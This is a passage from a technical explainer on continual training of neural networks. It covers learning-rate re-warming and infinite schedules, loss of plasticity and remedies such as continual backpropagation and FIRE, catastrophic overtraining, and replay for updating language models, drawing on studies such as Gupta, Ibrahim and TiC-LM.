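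Adam-Rel also requires knowing when the data change. Developers know this when they train robots in rounds, because each round starts with a new batch of attempts. Web text drifts slowly, so it has no clear moment of change unless the developer collects it into yearly updates.

### When plain gradient descent tracks better

*Adapt or Forget* compares Adam with plain gradient descent when the target moves. Sahu and colleagues conclude that Adam can do worse when drift dominates, because its averages of past gradients are out of date, and better when noise dominates, because averaging reduces it.

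Their bound for Adam contains a noise term proportional to (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) and a term for outdated gradients proportional to β₁². Raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the noise factor from 0.33 to 0.05 but raises the outdated-gradient factor from 0.25 to 0.81. A larger ε makes Adam less sensitive to fluctuations in v, which fits the remedy that worked for Lyle and colleagues. It may also slow adaptation.

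The bound is too loose to show which optimiser is better. Its assumptions imply that the term for outdated gradients is at least β₁²R², before multiplying by constants, where R is the width of the region the weights can occupy. With β₁ = 0.9, that is 81% of the largest possible squared error in that region. A larger upper bound for Adam also doesn't mean its actual error is larger.

The experiments are more direct evidence, but they are small. Sahu and colleagues used four artificial problems, including linear regression and a small network that learns to imitate another, and none involved language or robots. Plain gradient descent did better with high drift and low noise, and Adam did better with low drift and high noise. Researchers have also proposed other reasons for Adam's advantage on language models, such as the very uneven frequency of words, so these results don't justify replacing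 Adam in language models.

### Raising the learning rate for new data

A developer who resumes training after a cosine schedule must either keep the final low learning rate or raise it again, which is called re-warming. In the single-weight model, closing the same gap at a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as many steps, so keeping the low rate wastes computing power if the best weights have moved far. But a high rate moves the model away from weights that worked well on the old data.

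Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested re-warming the learning rate on a model with 410 million weights that had already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. They continued training on 297 billion tokens of a newer collection, SlimPajama. In different runs they raised the rate to a peak of 1.5, 3 or 6 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak over the first 240 billion tokens.

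All three re-warmed models ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. A higher peak learning rate led to a lower loss on SlimPajama but a higher loss on the old collection, so none of the rates tested gave both the most learning and the least forgetting.

Keeping the learning rate constant, without re-warming, gave the lowest loss on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens. The re-warmed models later overtook it, and the model trained from scratch did too after 200 billion tokens. Someone with a modest amount of new text may therefore do better without re-warming.

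Gupta and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up from 0% to 2% of the new data, which made little difference to the models' performance after 50 billion tokens. Starting directly at the peak learning rate caused a brief spike in the loss, with no lasting effect.

Re-warming the learning rate can raise a model's loss even when the data haven't changed. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the model on the Pile itself, its loss rose much as it had on SlimPajama, so distribution shift can't be the only cause. They report that the models didn't appear to recover, but these runs lasted only 50 billion tokens. If the runs followed the same schedule as the main ones, the learning rate was still about 90% of its peak when they ended, and the loss might have fallen further as the rate decreased.

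The shift in this experiment was also mild. SlimPajama comes from similar sources to the Pile and repeats some of its text. The model trained only on SlimPajama also improved steadily on the Pile. The results are good evidence that a model can benefit from a second large round of pretraining, but they don't show how high to re-warm the learning rate for a new language or a very different kind of text.

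### Schedules without a fixed end

An infinite learning-rate schedule avoids repeated re-warming by not lowering the rate all the way until somebody needs a finished model:

1. The rate rises to its peak during a warm-up.
2. It falls along a cosine to an intermediate value.
3. It stays at that value for as long as the developer wants to continue.
4. It drops quickly to its minimum, which produces a model ready for release.

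The developer saves a copy of the weights before the final drop in learning rate, then resumes training from that copy at the intermediate rate when new data arrive. For similar reasons, the K2-Horizon team decided to finish pretraining at the full learning rate and lower it in a later stage.

*Beyond Cosine Decay* (Singh, Janson and colleagues, 2026) compared this with repeated cosine schedules under stronger shifts than Gupta and colleagues used. Singh's team trained a 570-million-weight language model on 100 billion tokens of mostly English web text, then on 100 billion tokens of program code. Some runs used replay, which mixes old data into the new. In those runs, half of each batch came from the web text. The table gives average accuracy on seven English benchmarks after the training on code.

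| Schedule | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine, peak 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| Infinite, constant at 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 40.1% | 46.4% |
| Infinite, constant at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.3% | 46.8% |

The infinite schedule improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while replay improved it by 6 to 8. The model with the lower constant learning rate forgot less but had a slightly higher loss on code than the cosine model. At the higher constant rate, the loss on code was about the same as with the cosine schedule.

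After training on a further 100 billion tokens of German text, the models averaged 28.1% on German benchmarks under all three schedules. This is only a little above the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so these tests could hardly have distinguished between the schedules.

Results for images were similar. Singh and colleagues trained an image model on ImageNet, then on photos of places and finally on satellite pictures, without replay. They measured what its features retained by training a simple classifier on them:

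| Test | Repeated cosine | Infinite schedule |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, after training on ImageNet | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, after all three datasets | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Satellite pictures, after all three datasets | 62.3% | 62.1% |

The infinite schedule lost about 23 points on ImageNet instead of 27. That is a useful reduction for a change that needs no extra data, but most of the forgetting remained.

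It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the schedule's shape. In the language experiments, the repeated cosine returned to 3 × 10⁻⁴ for each new dataset, while the infinite schedules stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ or below. Gupta and colleagues found that lower peaks cause less forgetting, so a cosine re-warmed to 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁴ would be a fairer comparison. The average rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model held at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for its constant phase did slightly better on the English benchmarks than the cosine model, whose rate averages 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ as it falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that.

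With an infinite schedule, the developer still has to choose the constant learning rate. Singh and colleagues got the best results at the lower rate when they did not use replay and, for language, at the higher rate when they did. They recommend careful tuning, but the best rate depends on how far the data will shift, and the developer has to choose it before the new data arrive.

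## Why long-trained networks can learn new data less well

After long training, some networks learn new data more slowly or less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design, even with a suitable learning rate. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, the loss of old knowledge, because a network can retain everything it learned earlier and still learn new data poorly.

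### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Suppose a platform retrains its slang filter on 10,000 newly labelled posts. If the old filter can't get past 70% accuracy on those posts, while a fresh network reaches 99%, the old filter has lost some of its ability to fit new data, which would show in its training loss. If both reach 99% on those posts, but the old filter scores 80% on the following week's posts and the fresh network 88%, the old filter can still fit new data but generalises from it less well, which the training loss would not show.

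A fall in accuracy is not enough to diagnose either problem, since the new data may be harder. To account for this, Lyle and colleagues, in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, gave a trained network 2,000 training steps to learn an artificial task with random targets. They compared its final loss with that of a freshly initialised network on the same kind of task.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

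In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained small image networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet photo, such as cats and houses. The researchers trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images (3,000 training steps), then tested it on 200 other images. They then trained it on a new pair, keeping all its weights except those in the output layer, which they reset.

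The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about six million steps, they did little better than a linear classifier, which has no hidden units, and at some learning rates they did worse.

A second experiment was closer to how a developer might extend a real system. An 18-layer network first learned five classes of image from the CIFAR-100 dataset, and the researchers added five more at a time until it had all 100. Up to 40 classes, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same images, because its earlier learning helped. After that it did worse, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. It had kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting can't explain why it fell behind.

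Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by reinforcement learning. They changed the friction of the floor every two million time steps, ranging from very slippery to very rough. With standard settings, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Adam's oversized weight updates after a sudden change caused part of this decline. When the researchers adjusted Adam to prevent these updates, performance still declined substantially, though more slowly.

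Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every trial. Its training data had still been changing, because a robot that walks differently collects different experience. The network must also have forgotten a good way of walking, so this result combines forgetting with an inability to relearn. Experiments of this kind usually stop at 3 million steps, about when the decline began.

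### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units while training continues:

1. Gradient descent updates all the weights as usual.
2. The method updates a usefulness score for each hidden unit. The new score is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
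3. Units that have existed for more than a set number of updates become eligible for replacement.
4. Every so often, the method takes the eligible unit with the lowest score in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
5. The unit's age and score go back to zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's predictions at first. It can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output, which is usually not zero. Its score also starts at zero, so without the grace period in step 3 the method would immediately replace it again. The method rarely replaces units. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced only about one every 200 updates.

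The method eliminated the loss of learning ability on CIFAR-100 and prevented it over 5,000 of the two-class tasks. On the last of these tasks, the network's main advantage over a fresh one was speed. It needed 10 passes through the data instead of about 125, and its final accuracy was only slightly higher.

The usefulness score depends only on current data, so if a robot handled no cups for a month, the method might replace the units used to recognise cups. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address forgetting.

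### Inactive units and growing weights

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes a unit's weights so much that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and is called dead. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can't adjust them to make the unit active again. In a series of 800 tasks made by shuffling the pixels in images of handwritten digits, up to 25% of the units died with plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and about 60% died with Adam.

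Weights also tend to grow during training, so a step of the same size has less effect. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 1 by only 1%. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, and one can calculate the effect exactly. If η is the learning rate and N is the overall size (norm) of the weights, then

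effective learning rate = η/N² for plain gradient descent, or η/N for Adam

Doubling the weights halves the effective learning rate with Adam. With plain gradient descent it cuts the rate to a quarter, because the gradient shrinks too. As the weights grow, a developer who keeps the learning rate η constant may therefore be lowering the effective rate without noticing.

### Why gradient descent can't separate identical units

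A network can also lose capacity when several units come to do the same thing. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can't make the units differ again once they are exact duplicates.

A small robot example shows why. Suppose a network receives a cup's sideways position p and its depth q, and has to output the same two numbers as the place to reach for. It has two hidden units, which in this example simply output weighted sums. In the earlier data, cups always stood along one diagonal line, so a single number was enough to locate them, and both units learned to compute the same sum:

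h = a·p + b·q

Both units also have the same outgoing weights, c to the first output and d to the second. The outputs are then 2c·h and 2d·h, always in the ratio c to d, so the arm can only reach points on one line.

Now people start putting cups anywhere on the table. With one unit for p and one for q, the network could reach all of them. But if e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two outputs, the gradients are

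- for a: (e₁c + e₂d) × p
- for b: (e₁c + e₂d) × q
- for c: e₁ × h
- for d: e₂ × h

All of these are the same for both units, so each training step changes both in the same way. Training may turn the line the arm can reach, but the arm stays limited to a line. If p and q vary independently and by the same amount, even the best such network leaves half of the squared error, however long it trains.

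Random batches don't make the two units differ, because both units receive the same batch. Momentum doesn't either, and neither does Adam if its running averages are the same for both units. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also leave the units identical in this example because it would shrink both equally, although Joudaki and colleagues mention it as a possible exception.

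Noise that affects two identical units differently can separate them. Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening trained networks with exact copies of their units. In a simple network, adding noise 1% of the size of the gradient for a single step was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, also worked. In a vision transformer, a small disturbance moved the weights only a short way from the duplicated state.

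The researchers created those duplicates on purpose. Units in an ordinary network are more likely to become similar than identical, and gradient descent can separate similar units, though perhaps slowly. Dropout also helped in the copying test but made loss of plasticity worse in the digit tasks of Dohare and colleagues.

### Curvature and the search for a single cause

Networks can lose plasticity even when few of their units are inactive. Lyle and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the problem to the curvature of the loss. If the loss for a new task curves sharply around the current weights, a step size that would have worked at the start of training overshoots.

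In one experiment, gradient descent produced sharper curvature and more interference than a random walk that took steps of the same size. Interference means that reducing the error on one input increases it on another. Something about following the gradient therefore makes the problem worse, beyond the effect of moving away from the initial weights.

The same study tested weight size, inactive units and the diversity of units' responses, and found that none of them explained all the losses in learning ability. A common measure of diversity is effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns among the units' outputs. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with a high effective rank can still be completely unable to learn a new task. For a task with 100 inputs, the paper's example network has an effective rank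 of 98, but the new task depends on one of the two missing patterns, so the gradient is exactly zero. A wide enough random network would remove most of the error on the same task in one step.

Wang and colleagues describe this network as deliberately artificial, but it shows why a developer can't establish that a network is plastic without considering the new task. They propose a measure based on the size and consistency of the gradients for that task, and report that it ranked saved copies of small networks more accurately than earlier measures.

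### Raising the learning rate again

One possible remedy for the effects of weight growth is simply to raise the effective learning rate when new data arrive. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues tested this in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), on networks that could still fit new data but generalised poorly. They trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 images for 70 passes, then on the whole dataset for another 70. The first portion was a random sample, so the kind of image never changed, but starting with a small sample can still leave a network with lower final accuracy than training on all the images from the start.

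Restarting the learning-rate schedule for the second phase closed this gap, but only when the researchers also kept rescaling the weights to their original size. Final accuracy was then the same whatever fraction of the data the network had started with. Without rescaling, the updates were about as large but changed the network's features less. This supports the idea that a higher effective learning rate lets a network replace its old features instead of only slightly adjusting them to fit new examples.

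The developer doesn't have to know when the data will change, because a statistical test that detects shifts in the loss also worked as a signal to raise the learning rate. Such a test might detect a sudden change like a lamp failure but miss slow drift in web text.

Results on Atari games were less consistent. Repeatedly raising the rate improved scores in several games but made training unstable in others, including *Seaquest*. Raising it only during the first 40 million frames, then keeping it low, improved scores more reliably.

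The CIFAR-100 experiment by Dohare and colleagues is evidence that raising the nominal learning rate is not always enough. The rate returned to its full starting value every time new classes arrived, but the network still performed worse than a newly initialised one. The experiment used weight decay but didn't hold the size of the weights fixed. Gupta and colleagues also found that higher peak learning rates cause more forgetting in language models.

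### Abrupt and gradual change

Most of these experiments replace one task with another in a single step. Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that this exaggerates the problem. They point out that a word's old and new senses usually coexist for a time, as when "sick" came to mean "cool" as well as "ill".

In one test, a network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly had to learn new random labels for the same images. When the labels changed abruptly, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, each old label faded until all ten labels were equally likely, and then the new label was phased in. Making the change in two steps helped somewhat, and using 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect. In the main comparison, accuracy still fell slightly after about 35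 gradual changes.

They also tested a small language model on a series of invented ciphers, gradually replacing old examples with new ones instead of fading the labels. With abrupt changes, performance dropped sharply after 12 ciphers, but with 50 small steps it stayed high.

Liu and Mou attribute the difference to the shape of the loss surface. After a small change in the data, the best weights move only a little and gradient descent can follow them. After a large change, gradient descent may get stuck at a poor solution near the current weights. Their proof assumes that each change only slightly stretches or turns the loss surface around a good solution, which nobody has shown for real text or camera images.

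The fading labels are also an unusual gradual change because, halfway through, the network trains on targets that carry no information, which may help it undo what it memorised. Mixing old and new examples also worked, and is more like a change in word meaning.

Dohare and colleagues did find that a network could lose some of its ability to learn under slow change, in an artificial prediction problem where one input bit flipped at a time. With some activation functions, the error rose to that of a linear model. But the network had five hidden units and was trained to imitate a more complex one with 100, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

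For a language model, slow drift in vocabulary and topics is therefore unlikely to cause severe loss of plasticity by itself. But a developer who collects a year of text and then switches to it all at once turns that slow drift into a sudden change in the training data. Switching from English text to program code is more abrupt still. Phasing in the new data would make the change more gradual, provided the developer still has the old data to mix with it.

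A robot's surroundings can change suddenly, for instance when someone replaces a lamp or moves the robot to another factory. Liu and Mou suggest the same remedy for such changes, gradually raising the share of new examples in the training set. But even an abrupt change of lamp is milder than new random labels, because the correct movements stay the same and much of the earlier learning still applies. When Liu and Mou shuffled the pixels of handwritten characters but kept the labels, test accuracy fell by only around 10% over 100 tasks.

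How much learning ability a network loses also depends on how many times its task changes. Dohare and colleagues found that earlier training helped at first, and they expect their method to improve ordinary fine-tuning only slightly. A robot that has learned in three factories has faced far fewer changes than a network trained on 2,000 tasks in sequence. Developers can also avoid a long sequence by restarting each round from the original pretrained weights, as the RECAP team did.

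### Whether large language models lose plasticity

Direct evidence from large models is scarce because the experiments need so much computation. Dohare and colleagues estimate that a systematic study takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much as training one network. In their digit experiments, loss of plasticity was most pronounced in small networks, though even layers of 10,000 units showed some. Liu and Mou cut the language model in their cipher test, T5-small, down to one layer, partly to make the effect easier to study.

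In the re-warming experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the already trained models eventually did better on the new text than a model trained from scratch, so earlier training helped more than it hurt. But the experiment tested only one mild change of data, so it doesn't rule out a decline in the ability to learn after many updates.

A different problem may appear when pretraining continues for a very long time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower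 on general benchmarks, and was roughly level with a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

When the same model was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining continued to improve its performance on that task but made it lose more of its general abilities.

The saved copies came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so the later copies differ in learning rate as well as in amount of training. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, or fine-tuned with the same learning rate, the models with longer pretraining lost more performance. Past a certain amount of pretraining, this greater loss outweighed the benefit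 of training longer.

A simplified linear model shows how that can happen. It learns patterns from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength s removes s² of the error, but noise in the weights then adds k × s, where k depends on the noise and the size of the network. If k is 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.05, so the total error falls. Learning a pattern of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and adds 0.005, so the total error rises.

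A lower learning rate for fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also limit how well the model learns the new task. Even with the best rate chosen for each of six tasks, very long pretraining led to worse performance on the new task itself in two cases and on general web text in four.

Much of catastrophic overtraining is therefore a greater tendency to forget during fine-tuning. The lower AlpacaEval score is closer to loss of plasticity, since it measures the skill fine-tuning was meant to teach. The mechanism also differs from weight growth, which leaves each training step with too little effect on the network, whereas longer pretraining makes the same step more harmful.

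Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, at up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that it had less training for its size. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and OLMo-7B had received only about 430. If this ratio determined when the decline begins, the larger model would reach that point at around 17 trillion tokens. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, so these results support testing fine-tuning during a long pretraining run but don't justify stopping at a particular number of tokens.

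### Comparing resets and regularisation

Most remedies keep the weights small, reset part of the network or add randomness. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. Shrink and Perturb shrinks all the weights and adds noise. Spectral regularisation limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, and ReDo resets inactive units. Dohare and colleagues and Liu and Mou tested overlapping sets of these methods under abrupt changes:

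| Remedy | Dohare and colleagues | Liu and Mou |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Worked on two-class photo tasks, partly on shuffled digits | Worked in a residual image network, failed in a simpler network and on language |
| Shrink and Perturb | Almost solved shuffled digits, with the right amount of noise | Worked on language, unstable on images |
| Spectral regularisation | Not tested | Worked on language, unstable on images |
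| ReDo | Worse than L2 alone for the walking robot | Moderate on images, poor on language |
| Continual backpropagation | No lasting decline in the main tests | Not tested |

A plausible explanation for ReDo's poor results on language is that transformers usually use smoother units than ReLU. These rarely become completely inactive, so the method has little to reset. Continual backpropagation has the most consistent results in the table, but those results come from its developers, who needed to add some L2 regularisation for the walking robot. L2 alone required such a strong penalty on that task that the robot never learned to walk as well.

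It is less clear whether normalisation helps. Lyle and colleagues (2023) found that normalisation layers were among the most effective remedies, while Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the later decline worse. They used different kinds of normalisation and different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Partial resets also involve a dilemma, because a weak reset may not restore plasticity and a strong one erases useful learning. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, propose a way to choose the reset without tuning its strength. For each layer's weight matrix W, the method finds the closest matrix whose columns are at right angles to each other and have length 1:

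new W = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and shrinks another to a tenth, the new layer keeps both directions but scales each by 1. Han and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this rescaling limits curvature, keeps the units' activity more even and preserves a high effective rank. The method therefore addresses several of the proposed causes.

In practice, FIRE approximates the new matrix by repeating a short calculation that changes each stretching factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A factor of exactly zero stays zero, so this calculation could not separate the two identical units in the cup example. It should work better on units that are similar but not identical.

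Han and colleagues report that FIRE beat both ordinary continued training and standard resets in tests on images, reinforcement learning and a language model with about 100 million weights. FIRE added less than 1% to the training time. The language model trained first on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. In all the tests, the old data remained available for further training, so the results don't show how much a network would forget if it trained only on new data after the reset.

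## Updating a language model without losing what it knew

A network that can still learn from new data may lose old abilities in the process. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid it by retraining from scratch on the old and new text together, but this repeats the training already done on the old text.

### How new data overwrite old answers

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the current batch. If the batch contains only new data, the loss has no term for the old answers. The same weights produce the old and new answers, so an update can ruin an old answer without raising the loss.

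A linear model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. It already gives the right answer, 2, for an old example with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The right answer for a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is also 2.

1. For the new example the model outputs 1, so the error is −1.
2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the input, which is −1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂.
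3. At a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ rises to 1.5. The new output improves to 1.5, but the old output moves from 2 to 2.5.
4. Training ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new output is now correct, and the old one is 3.

The model could have fit both examples, since w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0 gives 2 in each case. Training on the two together finds those weights, because an error on the old example now contributes to the gradient and pushes w₂ down.

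One step on the new example changes the old output by

−(learning rate) × (new error) × (x_new · x_old)

where the last factor multiplies the matching inputs and adds the results. Here it is 1. If the new input had been (1, −1), it would have been 0 and the old answer would have survived. For small steps in a neural network, roughly the same formula holds with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the inputs.

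The new example in this model doesn't contradict the old one. In a related result for a simple classifier, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if training also fits their writing style.

Replaying some old data puts the missing term back into the loss, and a small amount can be enough. If the old example has a weight of only 5%, the linear model still ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, although it needs about four times as many small steps as with an equal mix.

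Replaying a small share of old data is less effective when the same input could call for either the old or the new behaviour. In a toy model with one old and one new kind of output, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best fit produces the old kind in exactly the proportion of replayed data, so with 5% replay, 5% of outputs would be the old kind. Most old text doesn't conflict with new text in this way, because the context shows which continuation fits.

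### The reference recipe

The re-warming experiments by Gupta and colleagues were an early stage of a larger project. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) added replay and a direct comparison with full retraining. Its recipe for continual pretraining is to raise the learning rate again, lower it along a cosine curve, and replay some of the old data.

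They again updated models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained some on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama and others on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Replayed tokens replaced new ones, so every run of a given length used the same amount of compute. With 5% replay, a 300-billion-token update contained 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones.

The table gives the final losses of models with 405 million weights. Before the update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

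| Share of replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, training on German raised the loss on the Pile by 1.39, which quadrupled the perplexity. Replaying 1% old data prevented about half of that increase, and about two thirds of the smaller increase after training on SlimPajama. In both cases, the loss on the new text hardly changed. Larger shares of old data reduced forgetting further but eventually slowed learning of the new text, so Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for SlimPajama, the milder shift, and 25% for German.

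With those shares, the two losses averaged 2.37 for the updated SlimPajama model and 2.35 for the retrained one. For German, both models averaged 1.75. In a further test, the researchers split SlimPajama by source and trained on one source after another. The results were poor, so they advise updating on a mixture.

In the same SlimPajama test without replay, a model with about 10 billion weights forgot slightly less than the small model (0.23 against 0.27). With 5% replay, its average loss was again within 0.02 of full retraining, and it averaged 47.7% on a set of English benchmarks, compared with 48.0% after full retraining.

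That average hides a large difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained model 37.8%. The updated model did only slightly better than random guessing, which gives 25%. Replay doesn't explain the low score, because the version without it scored only 29.9%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training overall, but a single run of each kind can't show whether more training would close the gap.

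### What retraining costs

Updating the existing Pile model takes 300 billion more tokens, while retraining on both collections takes 600 billion. The difference grows with repeated updates. Suppose a developer gets one new unit of text each year and uses all of it. Over ten years, updating one model annually takes 10 units of training, while training a new model from scratch each year on all the text so far takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

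Training a language model can take a lot of compute. Olmo 3 trained for 47 days on 1,024 GPUs before fine-tuning, which is about 1.2 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. An updated model usually needs fine-tuning again too, though that takes a smaller share of the compute.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two cases in which other developers used parts of the Ibrahim team's recipe at scale. Glorioso and colleagues trained a model on a further 50 billion tokens of high-quality text with 60% replay, and reported improvement without catastrophic forgetting. DeepSeek resumed from a copy of DeepSeek-V2 saved before the learning rate had fallen, and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The resulting model was much better at generating code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. Both teams were adding better or more specialised data, so neither case directly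 tests whether a model can stay current for years.

### Monthly updates over eleven years

To test ways of updating a language model over time, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, divided English web text into 114 monthly collections, one for each dump of the Common Crawl archive between May 2013 and July 2024. They removed duplicates only within each month and left out a standard quality filter that had been trained on data from all the months, so that information from later years would not influence the earlier training sets.

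*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2024), a shorter workshop paper from the same project, measured how outdated existing models had become. DataComp-LM models trained on data from before 2023 had up to 45% higher perplexity on the proper nouns in Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on those in earlier articles. One would expect the effect to be largest for names. The comparison also tests the same model on two different sets of articles, so the newer articles may just contain harder names.

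In the main experiments, models with 1 or 3 billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. The rest of the budget was divided equally among the other 113 months, which in a run of 220 billion tokens left just under 1 billion for each. Li and colleagues ran more than 150 experiments with three kinds of method:

- Learning-rate schedules, including a cosine repeated every month, either with the same peak each time or with falling peaks.
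- Replay, with either half of each month's tokens from older months or an equal share for every month so far.
- Penalties on change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that strongly affect predictions on older months. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) discourages outputs that differ from those of the previous month's model.

The comparison models are seven trained from scratch, about one every two years. The table gives each method's loss minus the loss of the last comparison model, retrained in July 2024. Lower is better, and a negative number means the method did better than that model. "Older" and "future" refer to text from before and after the latest update. Each updated model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 440 billion tokens.

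| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, same peak | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half old, falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Replay, equal share per month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
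| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new data gave the best results for the current month and the worst for older ones. Learning-rate schedules and elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting somewhat, but replay, which mixes old text into the new, nearly eliminated it. Giving every month an equal share replayed too much old text, because by the last month less than 1% of the training text was new. Half old and half new worked better over such a long series.

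The half-and-half mix with falling learning-rate peaks matched the series of retrained models on older text and beat it on current and future text. The mix used 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion in total, 2.6 times as many.

When the peak learning rate was the same for every monthly update, the best value was a thirtieth of the original peak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had returned to the original peak. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates, since a month of text contains far fewer tokens than the 200 or 300 billion that Ibrahim and colleagues used. A developer can't copy the earlier recipe without adjusting the learning rate to the amount of new data.

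### Why the best amount of replay varies

Replay helped on general web text but made the models worse on some subjects. The next table shows the same kind of loss difference for the latest version of four specialised kinds of text. PyTorch and NumPy are programming libraries, and the questions come from Stack Exchange sites.

| Text | New data only | Half old | Equal share per month | Retraining every two years |
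|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Programming questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

PyTorch came out in 2016, so web pages from 2013 to 2015 contain nothing about it, and replaying them uses up tokens that could have gone to relevant pages. NumPy, by contrast, dates from 1995 and appears most often in the older web dumps. Models trained only on new data got better at NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse. Mathematics also changes slowly, and the dumps from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics questions.

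Factual knowledge from Wikipedia depended less on replay. Models often did best on a month's articles years after training on that month's dump. Later dumps evidently repeated many of the same facts, which served as a natural form of replay.

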